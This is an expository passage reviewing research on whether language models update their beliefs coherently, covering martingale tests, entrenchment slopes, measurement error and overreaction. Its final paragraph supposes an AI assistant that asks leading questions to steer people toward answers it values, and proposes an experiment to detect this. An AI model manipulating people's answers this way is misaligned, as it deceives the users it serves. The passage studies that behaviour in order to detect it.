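Researchers have begun to test whether language models satisfy the martingale condition. In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) gave models a series of data points and let them generate more. Their example is a drug trial with 100 patients, halfway through. If a model invents results for some of the missing patients, it has learned nothing new about the drug, so its prediction for the next real patient should stay the same on average. They ran three experiments with artificial data on models including Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The condition held over short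 runs of invented data, but the predictions drifted over longer runs. Falck and colleagues call this effect "introspective hallucination" because a model's predictions change on average in response to data it generated itself.

The pattern differs for ordinary questions. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly with its earlier answers in view, and computed its exact probability for each option. The average probabilities drifted over about the first five answers and then settled. Showing the model five independently generated answers at the start largely removed the drift, and so did further training that penalised it, with no loss of accuracy. Kim and colleagues note that steady averages are necessary for the martingale condition but don't prove that it holds. The averages can also settle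 on a wrong answer, because a model that keeps reading its own replies may come to repeat them.

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, studied what happens when a model reasons at length. They tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on forecasting questions, on contested opinions from an online debating forum, and on decisions about whether to accept research papers. A second model read each step of the reasoning and estimated how confident the first one was. They then fitted the line

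change in belief = M × prior belief + constant

across the questions in each set-up. A positive slope M means that beliefs which start high tend to rise further, relative to those which start low. They call this entrenchment. M was positive in 51 of the 54 set-ups in which a model reasoned step by step. It averaged 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for the papers and 0.103 for the contested opinions. Instructions to think critically made little difference overall. When two copies of a model debated forecasting questions, 12 of the 18 slopes were negative, though none was statistically distinguishable from zero.

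A slope of this kind is weaker evidence of incoherence than it looks. The martingale condition concerns the agent's own expectations, while the slope measures what happened over a set of questions. Suppose a forecaster gives 0.6 to claims that turn out true 80 percent of the time and 0.4 to claims that turn out true 20 percent of the time. When she learns the truth, her credence rises by 0.2 on average in the first group and falls by 0.2 in the second. M is then 0.4/0.2 = 2, even though she only conditioned on the facts. The slope comes from her underconfidence, which is a fault of calibration. The slope can also miss real drift. If every credence rises by 0.1, the constant term accounts for the whole change and M is zero.

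He and colleagues have some evidence against the explanation that the model was only correcting its underconfidence. On forecasting questions, set-ups with slopes further from zero also had worse Brier scores, whereas such a correction should have made the model more accurate. They acknowledge that they didn't show the same connection for the research papers.

Errors in reading a model's beliefs create another problem, which Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) identify and correct in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*. If a reading of the prior belief is too high by chance, the next reading will probably be lower, and the model will seem to have lowered its belief. Suppose true prior beliefs vary with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the readings have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. A perfectly rational agent then shows a slope of −0.1²/(0.2²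 + 0.1²) = −0.2. Such errors make entrenchment look weaker than it is, so they can't explain the positive slopes that He and colleagues found, though they might explain some of the negative ones.

After this correction, Akke and colleagues found the opposite fault. Five frontier models chose successive batches of experiments from seven chemical and biological datasets, and saw the results after each batch. The slope was negative for every model, which means that the models overreacted to new data. A second measure also showed overreaction. For a coherent agent, the expected squared change in a credence p equals the expected fall in its uncertainty, measured as p(1 − p). For example, if a credence of 0.5 is equally likely to move to 0.9 or 0.1, both values are 0.16. The models' beliefs moved more than their uncertainty fell, especially after the first batch.

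The two results are compatible because Akke and colleagues studied models that received a stream of fresh evidence, while He and colleagues studied models that were mostly reasoning without any. Together, the results count against any general claim that language models are stubborn or that they are fickle.

It is also uncertain whether the credences a model states are its own. A credence, in Jeffrey's sense, is a price at which an agent would trade, and a model may not act on the beliefs it states. Akke and colleagues checked this by inferring a second set of beliefs from the experiments the models chose, and found a correlation of 0.76 with the beliefs stated in their reasoning. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) compares stated beliefs with those that a simple statistical probe reads from inside the model. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) looks for Dutch books among a model's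 answers to related forecasting questions, both within one chat and across separate ones. If the answers from separate chats fit no single set of probabilities, the model may have no single opinion to drift from.

Passing a coherence test would not settle the matter either. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) measures the correlation between the changes in a model's log odds and the changes that its own likelihoods imply, so a model that made every change twice as large as those likelihoods imply would still get a perfect score.

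Predictable drift shows that something is wrong with the stated probabilities, if only in their calibration, and that someone who knows the pattern could improve on them. It doesn't show that the model steered its beliefs or has a tendency to. These tests follow a model along one course of action, but riggability depends on a comparison between courses, so a model could pass all of them and still ask a leading question when it had the chance. To test for this, an experimenter could let the lunch assistant choose its own wording, keep people's tastes the same, and raise the value of the roast from 10 to 20. If the assistant then pressed people harder to say "roast", it would be scoring its questions by the answers it expected to get.
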